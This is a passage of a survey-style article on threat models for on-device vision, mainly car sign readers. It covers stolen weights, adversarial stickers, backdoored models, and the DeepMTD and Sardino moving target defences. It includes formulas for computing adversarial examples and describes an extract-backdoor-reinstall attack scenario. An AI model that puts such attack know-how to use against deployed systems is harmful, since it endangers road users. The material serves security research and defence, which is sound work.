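# Threat models for on-device machine vision: stolen weights, leaked training data and insiders

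## What a threat model for on-device vision specifies

On-device machine vision is image recognition that runs on the same device as the camera, without a server. Phones, doorbell cameras, drones and cars use it because it responds faster, works without a network, and keeps the pictures on the device. In exchange, the manufacturer loses the physical control that an operator has over a model on a server, because the model ships inside the product and anyone who buys one can open it.

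A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, what resources the attacker has, and which attacks the defender leaves out of account. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count the threat model as part of the defence because it fixes the conditions under which the defence should hold and the exact guarantee it offers. They argue that this makes the defence testable. Without a threat model, a claim that a system is "secure" is either impossible to refute or very easy to refute, for example by sawing down the road sign that the system is meant to recognise.

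A car that reads traffic signs has every part that a threat model must cover. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found camera-based sign recognition at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The model can be small. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, trained one on a German collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign, each resized to 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the input is 3,072 numbers, and the output is a score for each kind of sign. Their classifier got 96.64% of the validation pictures right. A production system also has to find the sign in the road scene before classifying it, which makes the attacker's work harder but doesn't change the definitions.

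### From the camera to the dashboard

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a car's vision system into stages that run from sensing through data processing and perception to output for the driving software. An attacker can interfere before the first stage because road signs stand on public ground. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing the classifier to read it as 80 without anyone touching the car.

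Inside the device, a link carries the raw image from the sensor to the image signal processor, which turns it into a usable picture. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes how an attacker can insert hardware on this link that supplies fake video, which the host system accepts as its own camera's output. Software then resizes the picture and adjusts its colours to fit the model's input, and attackers can target that code too. A survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), cites an attack that made Android apps' results worse by tampering only with steps such as resizing, rotation and colour adjustment, leaving the model files unchanged.

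The model's weights are in flash storage while the car is off and in working memory while the model runs. The threat model of *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) assumes that someone holding the device can read any unprotected data in flash. Encrypting the file protects the weights only until the car starts, because an ordinary chip needs them in plain form to compute with them. On many embedded chips, the main processor shares its working memory with the accelerator, the unit that does the neural network's arithmetic. *Tessera* (2026) describes an attack that recovered 100% of the weights of three networks, two of them image classifiers, from an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, the same board on which Song and colleagues timed their own models. The attack exploits no software flaw, but it requires deep control of the operating system, which the owner of a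 development board normally has and the buyer of a locked production unit may not.

The accelerator also leaks information through side channels, which are physical signals such as power draw or electromagnetic emission that depend on what the chip computes. The next stage is the output, and how the system handles it affects how hard an attack is. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign readers commonly store a sign's type and position once they have detected it, and clear the entry only when the car has passed the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants the car to register a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If a sticker fools the model 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, the sticker hides it on about 35% of approaches (0.9 to the tenth power).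 A fake sign with the same 90% success rate would register almost always.

When a defender blocks one attack, the attacker tends to try another. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in an earlier survey also labelled *SoK*, illustrate this with Alice, who wants the model inside a health app, and Bob, who defends it. Bob encrypts the model file, so Alice tries to copy the model from memory while the app runs. Bob moves the computation into a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system, so Alice listens to the traffic between that area and the rest of the chip. When Bob scrambles the traffic, she sends the model inputs, collects the outputs and trains a copy. If a car maker only encrypts the sign reader's model file, an attacker could still try to copy the model from memory or train a copy from its outputs.

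### Goal, knowledge, access, resources, exclusions

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a loss. The sign reader protects people, so an attacker who makes it misread a stop sign attacks safety. Producing the weights takes money and labelled data, and a rival who copies them attacks the secrecy of the design. Training pictures can show faces, number plates or front doors, so recovering them from the model is an attack on privacy. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, point out that a thief may want the model for its commercial value or to make the next attack easier.

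Even when the concern is safety, a threat model needs to state the attacker's goal precisely. An attacker may be content with any wrong answer, or may need a stop sign to be read as one particular speed limit, which is harder. Some goals are also easier to describe than to find in practice. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers often repeat the scenario of the sabotaged self-driving car, though real adversaries may have little financial reason to cause such harm.

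Knowledge and access are easy to confuse, but an attacker can have one without the other. For example, someone who can put a sticker on a road sign may know nothing about the car's model, and a car owner may have copied every weight without having access to the neighbour's car. Resources cover money, laboratory equipment, computing time, and the number of inputs the attacker can submit before someone notices. Defenders sometimes assume a system is stronger because attacking it takes more resources. By the standard of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten has gained no robustness.

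A threat model also specifies which attacks it excludes, and these exclusions limit what its guarantees cover. Joud and colleagues assume an attacker who can hold a probe over the chip and record its emissions. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* excludes that attack, along with deliberately induced faults, invasive changes to the hardware and denial of service, and cites the standard threat model for its type of chip. Both choices are legitimate, but the second paper's guarantee does not cover a thief with the first paper's equipment. Song and colleagues exclude physical access to the victim's car because someone with that access would mount a more direct and devastating attack. That reasoning applies to a saboteur but not to an owner who wants to copy the design, since the owner would be attacking their own device.

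*TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor that checks a running model for abnormal behaviour. Its threat model is unusual in assuming an attacker who knows the model completely but does not exploit how the monitor works.

| Threat model | What the attacker has | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The complete factory model, from a purchased unit or a software release | Physical access to the victim's device |
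| Wang and colleagues | Publicly available models and a sticker or poster | Knowledge of the car's own architecture and weights |
| Joud and colleagues | Inputs, outputs, power and electromagnetic measurements from the device or a clone | Influence on training or deployment |
| *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* | The device in hand, including unprotected flash storage | Side channels, induced faults, invasive hardware changes, denial of service |
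| *TERMon* | Full knowledge of the weights and control of the input, or the ability to flip bits in stored weights | Use of the monitor's features or decision rule; faults elsewhere in the chip |

The choices made in a threat model shape which defences get built. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concern theft of intellectual property. Adversarial attacks, which threaten safety, make up roughly a third of the attack papers, but the reviewers could not match any defence paper to them. The review covered only work specific to on-device inference, so it leaves out a large general literature on resisting adversarial inputs. Still, defences for on-device models have mostly protected the manufacturer's property.

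### White box, black box and the arithmetic of a misread sign

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients on it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or has no access to the model at all. Grey-box cases fall in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data and any defences.

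The difference matters because of how people construct adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gives the wrong output. Let x be a photograph of a stop sign, written as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Let f be the classifier, and d a list of 3,072 changes. The attacker solves

minimise D(x, x + d) subject to f(x + d) ≠ "stop", with every value of x + d between 0 and 1.

To make the car read one particular wrong sign t, the attacker replaces the condition with f(x + d) = t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses this form. D measures the size of the change, which may be the number of altered values (the L0 distance), the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2), or the largest single change (L∞). The final condition keeps the result a valid image.

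As it stands the problem is awkward, because a label jumps from "stop" to something else without warning and offers no direction to search in. The attacker gets round this by working with the scores behind the label. Write Z_i for the score of sign i, and define

g = max( largest Z_i among the signs other than t, minus Z_t ; −κ ).

The quantity g is positive while some other sign outscores the target and falls to zero or below once the target leads; κ sets how big a lead the attacker wants. The attacker minimises the size of d plus c times g, where the constant c balances a small change against a confident error. This sum varies smoothly enough for gradient descent. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes how each of the 3,072 input values affects the sum in one backward pass. The attacker shifts the picture slightly in the direction that reduces the sum, recomputes,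 and repeats, with an outer search to tune c. Song and colleagues used this method to attack their own models.

Song and colleagues say such small changes are enough because of the linear nature of the networks, and a toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose that near a given picture a score behaves like a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, where each weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights, which the gradient provides, can shift every input by 0.01 in the helpful direction and move the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.3.

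Without the weights, an attacker who probed each input value separately would need about 3,000 queries to estimate a single gradient. Vassilev and colleagues report that more efficient recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total. Both figures assume an interface that answers queries, and a car's dashboard is poorly suited to that.

Real stickers complicate the formula because they are visible, cover only part of the sign, and must work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise over a range of simulated views instead of one photograph. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model matches real threats badly, but they defend it as a minimum because a vision model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

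An attacker who cannot get the target model may train or obtain a stand-in, called a surrogate, run the white-box calculation on it, and hope the result also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it happens because models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between classes. In tests by Song and colleagues, adversarial examples computed on one model misled newly trained models with a probability of 7% to 17%.

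Tests on commercial cars gave similar results. Wang and colleagues chose a black-box threat model because manufacturers keep their systems closed and, they judged, nobody had an effective general method for reverse-engineering them. They took published attacks that hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, computed them on public surrogate models, and tested them in drives with four commercial car models. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Of 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, but the other two worked every time, so an attacker willing to try many cars can find a vulnerable one.

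Stolen weights give an attacker only part of what is needed. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for the stored sign detections, some attacks that had looked 50% to 90% successful fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The weights let an attacker optimise an attack for one frame, but the car's decisions depend on more than one.

### Input-level, model-level and execution-level attackers

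Huang and colleagues sort attackers on mobile devices by where they interfere. An input-level attacker, such as someone who uses a sticker to fool the model, controls the data that reaches the model but leaves the model and the device unchanged. A model-level attacker accesses the stored model to copy it or to alter its weights or structure. An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the device while it loads and runs the model, to try to recover weights or private data from memory or side channels.

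On phones, they consider the input-level attacker the least practical of the three, because the owner normally decides where the camera points. Model-level attackers are often more practical, since they can work on a copy of the app installed on their own phones. Execution-level attackers are practical for the same reason when they study their own devices, but assuming they can spy on live execution on somebody else's device is a much stronger assumption.

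For a car, the ranking of attackers by control over the input is reversed, because the driver does not choose what stands beside the road and a stranger can put a sticker there at night. The other two judgements carry over well. Taking the weights out of one's own car requires skill and patience, whereas changing the weights in someone else's car requires access to it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that needs both. The attacker extracts a traffic-sign model, plants a backdoor in it (a hidden response to a particular mark), reassembles the system around the altered model and puts the mark on real signs. Many people could extract the model and mark the signs, but the scenario depends on getting the altered model to run in the victim's device.

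One person can also hold several of these positions in turn. An attacker can copy the weights from a purchased car, use them to compute a sticker, and put the sticker on a public sign. That attacker has acted at the model level and then at the input level, without approaching the victim's vehicle. Huang and colleagues warn that having the model is not enough for a working attack, since the altered input still has to reach the camera.

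### Kerckhoffs's principle and the static model

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One held that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs also required keys that are easy to change. Any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them quickly.

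Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They accept that a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system, but the defence method itself does not qualify. Published attacks support their position. Vassilev and colleagues list one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defences, in each case with attacks fitted to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds seven more. By this standard *TERMon* sets itself an easy test, because its threat model gives the attacker the weights but not the monitor's decision rule. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that does not show how the defence will fare against later attacks.

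*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* allows a threat model to treat the weights as a secret key, provided the attacker is granted at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. The sign reader's weights still make a bad key, because replacing them means retraining the model and updating every car. Each vehicle sold also contains a copy of the weights that an attacker could try to extract.

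Song and colleagues describe the usual practice as a static model: the factory trains one network, installs it in every unit, and leaves it unchanged until the next software upgrade. This gives attackers time to develop an attack and lets them reuse it on many units. Suppose an attacker spends some amount C to buy a car, extract its model and compute a sticker that fools it. If every car had its own weights, preparing attacks on a thousand cars would cost about a thousand times C. With a static model the attacker spends C once, and the sticker should work on every car that runs the same version. One opened unit can therefore lead to a fleet-wide attack. The attacker still has to put the sticker where those cars will pass, and the manufacturer can end the attack with an update if it learns of the theft. Song and colleagues instead treat the factory model as already stolen and have each car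 train its own variants after the sale, an approach known as moving target defence.

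## DeepMTD and Sardino, which assume the factory model is stolen

Moving target defence came to vision models from computer networks, where a machine can keep changing its address so that an attacker's traffic goes to the wrong place. Song and colleagues described a first version for a car's sign reader in 2019, and *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021) tested it against attackers who know how it works. The same group then built Sardino, a much faster successor.

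### What the attacker holds

Song and colleagues assume that an attacker may read the factory model from a device's memory or steal it in a data breach, or that an employee may hand it over out of resentment or because an outsider tricked them. Car makers have had insider incidents, so the last route is realistic. The attacker also gets the training pictures, because DeepMTD keeps them on the device. With the model and pictures, the attacker can run white-box attacks on the factory model, or on any model trained from the same data, and paste the resulting pattern on a road sign.

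The attacker cannot break into the computer of the car they want to fool or learn the random numbers it draws, although they may know the distribution behind them. These numbers serve as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense, since they are easy to replace and differ from car to car. Song and colleagues call the car's own models only a "quasi-secret", because the attacker knows both the factory model and the method for generating new models from it.

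### Twenty variants in every car

DeepMTD makes new models from the factory model when the car is idle, for instance while it charges overnight. For each table of weights, it multiplies the smallest and largest values by a setting w, which is 0.2 by default. It then adds a separate random number between these two products to every weight. In a table whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, each weight moves by up to 0.1 either way.

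The car retrains this shaken network on all the original training pictures. It stops when accuracy on held-out pictures has not risen for five passes through the data, and keeps the weights from the best pass. Retraining a shaken copy is quicker than training from scratch. At the default setting, a traffic-sign network needed 13 passes instead of 22, and a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, needed 13 instead of 44.

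The car repeats this 20 times with fresh random numbers to make 20 variants of the sign reader. Every sign picture then goes to all the variants, and DeepMTD checks whether they agree. At the strictest setting, a single differing answer raises an alarm, but the manufacturer can lower the threshold so that, for example, 60% agreement is enough. In the autonomous mode, the car uses the most frequent answer even after an alarm. In the human-in-the-loop mode, it asks the driver to read the sign after an alarm and otherwise uses the most frequent answer.

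The design relies on adversarial examples transferring poorly between models. Examples that fooled the factory model every time misled a single new model in only 7% of cases on traffic signs and 17% on CIFAR-10. A single replacement model would therefore stop most attacks but give no warning of the rest. With 20 new models, 51% of the adversarial examples produced some disagreement. The models were unanimous on the other 49%, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. When a model was wrong, it often gave a label other than the one the attacker wanted, which makes a wrong majority less likely.

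If 20 models each erred 7% of the time, independently of one another, they would all agree on only about 23% of the examples (0.93 to the twentieth power). They actually agreed on about half because their errors overlap. Many examples fool no variant, while others fool several at once. An attacker who can find more examples that fool several variants will do better.

DeepMTD works well against attackers who only use the factory model. On traffic signs, its successful defence rate was 98.9% when the driver answered alarms and about 2% of clean pictures raised a false one. Accuracy without an attack stayed at around 97%, close to the factory model's. The method needs a good base model, though. On CIFAR-10, where the base network got only 79.62% of the validation pictures right, the variants gave different answers so often that more than 20% of clean pictures raised an alarm at the strictest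 setting.

### Attackers who copy the procedure

The 2021 paper gives the attacker the whole recipe. This attacker takes the stolen model and the training pictures, makes 20 variants in the same way as the car does, and looks for one change to a picture that fools them together. The white-box attack described earlier needs only a small alteration for this. Instead of one quantity g, which falls to zero or below once the target label leads, the attacker adds up one for each variant:

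minimise D(x, x + d) + c × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_20).

Song and colleagues first tried such examples on the same 20 variants that the attacker had used to compute them. A car would face this attack if its variants never changed and somebody stole them. The examples fooled the set 50% of the time on digits, 57% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on traffic signs. A fixed set of models is harder to fool than a single model, which was fooled every time, but it still fails about half the time.

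On traffic signs, the examples misled a single new variant, unseen by the attacker, 51% of the time, compared with 7% for examples computed on the factory model alone. A change that fools 20 variants exploits something they have in common, so it tends to fool a new variant too.

For DeepMTD as a whole, the successful defence rate on traffic signs fell from 98.9% to 72%, again at about 2% false alarms and with the driver answering. The test started from 100 sign pictures, so the 72% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The alarm is also less reliable. With the strictest threshold and a somewhat larger random shift, six examples in a hundred raised no alarm, and the variants had the right answer for only one of those six. The ordinary attackers' examples that raised no alarm had all been harmless.

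Song and colleagues brought the defence rate on signs back to 99%, at 4% false alarms, by training the variants from random weights instead of from perturbed copies of the factory model, which takes more training. But the attacker they describe still makes variants by perturbing the factory model, and so no longer copies the car's procedure. An attacker who knew about the change would train from random weights too. The 99% is therefore weaker evidence than the 72%.

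The attacks were also mild because they used the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image (κ = 0 in the earlier formula). On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues saw transfer increase as the changes grew. They kept the changes small so that people would not notice them, but a sticker on a real sign can be quite visible and still pass for graffiti.

An attacker who has only the training pictures can still train a surrogate model. Song and colleagues gave this attacker a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a model on many different pictures. It fooled a new model almost as often (37% of the time) as the model it came from (38%). DeepMTD stopped 84% of these attacks with false alarms on 5% of clean signs, and 95% with false alarms on 11%. The gain is smaller than it looks, because more than 60% of the attacks would have failed with no defence.

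### The intruder left out

All these results hold only while nobody reads the variants running in the victim's car. Song and colleagues exclude anyone who can read them, arguing that such a person would attack the car directly. That argument is sound for a saboteur who can write to the car's computer.

It is much weaker for an intruder who can read but not write. A software flaw that exposes memory, or a probe that picks up the chip's emissions, can reveal the weights without giving any control over the car. Access may also be brief. A mechanic alone with the car for an hour could copy the variants and later put a sticker on a road sign. Some saboteurs would prefer that route even with full access, because it leaves no trace of tampering in the car.

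DeepMTD helps against the mechanic, because the copied variants become outdated as soon as the car makes new ones. It offers little protection against someone with lasting access, and the 50% to 57% success rate against a known set of variants shows roughly what that person could achieve. Excluding this attacker is reasonable for stickers aimed at strangers' cars because a stranger's running model is hard to read, which is a better reason than the one DeepMTD gives.

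DeepMTD also exposes its training data. It retrains in the car on the full set of training pictures, 34,799 for traffic signs, so every buyer receives a copy. Leaking pictures of road signs is harmless, but a doorbell camera that trained variants of a face recogniser this way would carry other people's faces into every buyer's home.

### Forty-five minutes of training and twenty answers per sign

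Making the 20 sign readers took about 45 minutes on the Jetson AGX Xavier, which has a good graphics processor for embedded hardware. An electric car can do this while charging, but a petrol car would have to run it from its battery, which could drain if several vision tasks each need their own variants.

Running 20 networks on every sign also takes time, and running them in parallel hardly helps because the board's graphics processor is soon full. DeepMTD therefore starts with three randomly chosen variants and adds more, one at a time, only if they disagree. At the strictest setting, clean pictures needed 4.1 variants on average and adversarial ones 13.4. Stopping early lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points and the defence rate by 2.2 points at 4% false alarms. On the Xavier at full power, a clean sign took about half a millisecond, well within the time between two video frames.

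A manufacturer could avoid the on-board training by making different model variants for each car at the factory. Song and colleagues regard this as a weak form of moving target defence, because each car's models stay fixed. It would still stop an attacker who opens one car from compromising the fleet. In 2026, researchers revisited the idea with per-user model variants for phone apps.

### Sardino and fresh weights for every frame

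*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the retraining with a generator, a small neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. The car feeds it 256 random numbers, and it returns a complete sign classifier with two convolutional layers and an output layer. Generating one classifier takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with more than two minutes for each DeepMTD variant. A set of 100 takes about 10 milliseconds, so the car can make a new set for every video frame, check whether the classifiers agree, as DeepMTD does, and then discard the set. The car no longer needs to store the training pictures on board.

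The manufacturer trains the generator to produce classifiers that label pictures correctly and whose weights vary as much as possible from one draw to the next. Meanwhile, a third network learns to make small changes to the pictures that mislead the classifiers, so the generator learns to produce classifiers that resist them. Across 100,000 generated sign classifiers, accuracy ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained one.

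The published version of *Sardino*, by Song, Yan and colleagues, gives the group's fullest account of the attacker. One attacker has the training data, or has rebuilt something similar by feeding pictures to the sign reader and recording its answers. Another has the generator, perhaps after persuading an employee of the car factory to hand it over. A third is an insider who can frequently read the networks in use, and the paper recommends renewing them on every frame to defend against this person. The threat model excludes an intruder who obtains every new set of networks as it appears, because such an intruder would attack the car directly. The insider case weakens that argument, since the insider already has the access that supposedly makes stickers pointless, yet Song and colleagues consider the case worth defending against.

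For the attacker who has the training data, the Sardino paper tests four kinds of attack, each computed on a surrogate model. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack fooled the surrogate, then the successful defence rates of Sardino and of a single network hardened by adversarial training.

| Attack | Fooled the surrogate | Sardino, at about 2% false alarms | Adversarially trained network |
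|---|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 97.4% | 96.3% | 35.7% |
| Smallest change found by optimisation | 100% | 97.5% | 25% |
| One pattern for all pictures | 45% | 91.5% | 85% |
| Patch covering part of the sign | 33.1% | 88.2% | 68% |

The patch attack most resembles a real sticker, and Sardino is least effective against it. It was also the weakest attack to begin with, failing on about two thirds of the pictures even against the surrogate.

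Sardino's result against an attacker with the generator is less clear. If the attacker somehow had the exact set of networks in use, Sardino would stop 48% of their examples at a 1.1% false alarm rate and 63% at 5.2%. Song and colleagues report "much higher" defence rates against an attacker who has only the generator and must make a stand-in set, but they show these rates only as a curve. The generator-only case matters most for a stolen factory model, because the generator is itself a static model.

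Renewing the classifiers on every frame also leaves no time to check them. A manufacturer would want to know that a new set works before a car relies on it, but Song and colleagues report that checking a set of 100 on 4,410 pictures takes about 7.2 seconds on the Xavier. At 50 km/h a car covers about 100 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters against stickers, since nobody can read the networks, compute a sticker and put it up in seven seconds. It would matter against an attacker who projects light or uses a screen beside the road.

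Sardino ran in real time when Song and colleagues mounted it behind a car's windscreen and drove it around Singapore for about half an hour at a time, staying close to its targets of 33, 42 and 50 milliseconds per frame. It was also good at rejecting things the preceding detector had mistaken for signs, such as a mailbox or a shop's signboard. Song and colleagues did not test adversarial examples on the road, arguing that results against attackers who can alter every pixel give a lower bound on the defence's performance. The table casts some doubt on that, because the confined but conspicuous patch beat Sardino more often than the pixel-by-pixel changes did.

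### Small networks and a driver who never errs

The tested sign readers are tiny by current standards and work on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Production networks have more weights to perturb, retrain or generate, so neither the 45 minutes nor the 0.1 milliseconds carries over to them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that factory models can be more sophisticated than theirs. They argue that retraining from a perturbed copy preserves the manufacturer's manual tuning, whereas training from random weights may need far more data and time. That is fair, but it means that the remedy with the near-perfect defence rates is least practical for large networks, which would have to rely on the method that scored 72%.

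Both systems also protect only the stage that classifies a sign after the car has found it. DeepMTD assumes that detection works normally. An attacker who hides a stop sign from the detector bypasses the 20 variants, and hiding signs was one of the goals in the commercial tests by Wang and colleagues. Sardino suggests giving the detector its own changing set of networks and splitting the processing time between the two, but does not implement this.

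The headline defence rates count every detected attack as defeated, on the assumption that the driver then reads the sign correctly. Song and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the attacker keeps the change too small for people to notice, so it should not fool a person even if it fools the network. They add that their analysis can be extended to include human mistakes, and that human help is worthwhile as long as the human is more accurate than the machine.

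A person who looks at the sign will probably read it correctly, but the tests involved no drivers, so they don't show whether one would look up in time, read the car's question and answer it before the junction. When attackers copied the procedure, 94 of their 100 examples raised an alarm at the strictest threshold and one more was harmless, which gives a defence rate of 95% if the driver responds correctly to every alarm. If the driver missed one alarm in ten, the rate would drop to about 86%. False alarms make lapses more likely, because people tend to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. At a false alarm rate of 4%, the car asks one unnecessary question for every 25 clean pictures of signs.

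### Attackers who average over the randomness

Randomness hides which model is running, but the attacker may still know the distribution it comes from. Let r stand for the random numbers and f_r for the model they produce. The attacker can draw many values of r, compute the gradient on each resulting model, and follow the average towards a single change d that maximises

the average over r of loss(f_r(x + d), y),

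where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the model is. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* got past randomised defences in this way. The attacker who copies DeepMTD's procedure is doing much the same thing with a sample of 20 models.

How well the averaging attack works depends on how much the models have in common. In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) criticised DeepMTD because retraining shaken copies of one base model "cannot effectively guarantee the diversity of member models". The 2021 results support them, since transfer to an unseen variant rose from 7% to 51% when the attacker used 20 variants instead of one model. Still, 72% of averaging attempts failed, whereas a random defence would have done no better than a fixed one if its models had shared every weakness.

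Sardino tries to add the missing diversity by rewarding variation in the weights. That is an indirect measure, because two networks can have quite different weights and still make the same mistakes. An attacker who steals Sardino's generator can also draw 10,000 classifiers in about a second on the car's own board, although computing gradients on them takes longer. The paper describes an attack on one stand-in set but does not report what happens when the attacker averages over thousands of draws, so Sardino's resistance to a thief with the generator remains uncertain.

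Changing the networks on every frame can even help an attacker. Suppose a sticker has a 5% chance of making each new set of networks give the wrong answer without raising an alarm. If the draws are independent and the sign is in view for 60 frames, there is about a 95% chance that at least one frame will go wrong. In a car that stores the signs it detects, one wrong frame could be enough to register a false speed limit. If the networks stayed the same all day, the sticker would tend either to work on a given car or to fail. A manufacturer could fix this by requiring several frames to agree, which has little to do with how often the weights change.

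### Adversarial training and the claim about secrecy

Song and colleagues present their approach as an answer to static defences, which they say depend on the attacker's ignorance. They apply this criticism to adversarial training too, but there it is mostly wrong, because adversarial training doesn't rely on secrecy and researchers normally test it by giving the attacker the full weights.

The method puts the attack inside the training. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation, in which the trainer looks for weights w that solve

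minimise over w: the average over training pictures of [ the maximum of loss(f_w(x + d), y) over all changes d no larger than ε ].

The trainer approaches the inner maximum by taking a few gradient steps from a training picture to find the change within the limit ε that increases the current network's loss most. The trainer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly. Because the weights have changed, the trainer computes new attacks for the next batch. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

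Tests of such networks used to overstate their robustness. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, was built to make the tests harder to game. *Auto-ART* reports that when Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, used it to re-examine more than 50 defended models, the robustness previously claimed for most of them was more than 10 percentage points too high. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for this kind of robustness.

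*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses leaderboard data for 98 CIFAR-10 models published up to 2024. The best classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with averages of 87.49% and 53.44%. Even the best network therefore errs on about a quarter of pictures when a white-box attacker, who has all its weights, may change each pixel only slightly. That quarter includes the 6.4% it gets wrong with no attack. This is far from secure, but DeepMTD and Sardino assume a weaker attacker, who doesn't have the weights of the running networks.

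Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures. The leading one trails the best conventional model by 5.9 points, and Bunzel found an average gap of 7.59 points between robust CIFAR-10 networks and conventional ones of the same or a similar architecture. A car using a robust network would lose a few points of clean accuracy on every journey but benefit from the protection only when somebody attacks.

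Small devices are also at a disadvantage because larger networks tend to be more robust. The leading model is 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. A mid-sized network compared in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) got 86% of clean pictures right and about 50% under the strongest attacks. An 18-layer network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) got 47% right at the smallest of four perturbation sizes and 11% at the largest. Once trained, a hardened network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, so a small device must either provide the memory and computing time for a larger network or accept less robustness.

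Qian and colleagues tried to get round this with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. They hardened a large teacher in a data centre, trained several small students from it, made the students differ from one another, and had the system choose at random which one answered. This raised accuracy by about 43% against a strong black-box attack. They did not consider an attacker who had the students' weights, which is the kind of attacker DeepMTD assumes.

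In the Sardino table, adversarial training looks far worse than its white-box record would suggest. This is partly because Sardino passes doubtful pictures to a human who never errs, while the hardened network must classify every picture without help. The gap also reflects a real weakness that Song and colleagues correctly identify. Adversarial training protects against the kind and size of change the trainer anticipated, so a network trained against faint changes spread over the whole picture won't necessarily resist a bright patch covering a corner, which is what a road attacker would use.

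The two approaches can also work together. The threat model in Song and colleagues allows for a factory model that already withstands specified adversarial examples, so a manufacturer could harden the factory model first and let each car make variants of it. The variants might lose some of that hardening if the car perturbs their weights and retrains them in the ordinary way. Keeping it would require adversarial training in the car, which takes about eleven times the computation with ten attack steps per batch. Retraining would then take about eight hours instead of 45 minutes, which the car could do overnight while charging, and the method should offer some protection even against an intruder who reads the variants.

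### Filtering the picture before the network sees it

The least demanding defence for a small device is to clean up the input. Blurring a picture, compressing it or reducing its number of colours might remove a faint adversarial change while leaving the sign readable, and the manufacturer doesn't have to retrain the model. Song and colleagues dismissed such transformations because an attacker who knows about them can compute adversarial examples that survive them. A result from September 2026 suggests that on common edge models the transformations may fail even when the attacker doesn't know about them.

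Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six of these filters in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*: blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, coarsening the colour values, shrinking and re-enlarging the picture, and blurring followed by JPEG compression. They ran the filters on two networks designed for small devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, and on ResNet50, a larger conventional network. The two small networks save computation by filtering each channel of the picture separately and then mixing the channels. Earlier tests of the filters had mostly used conventional networks.

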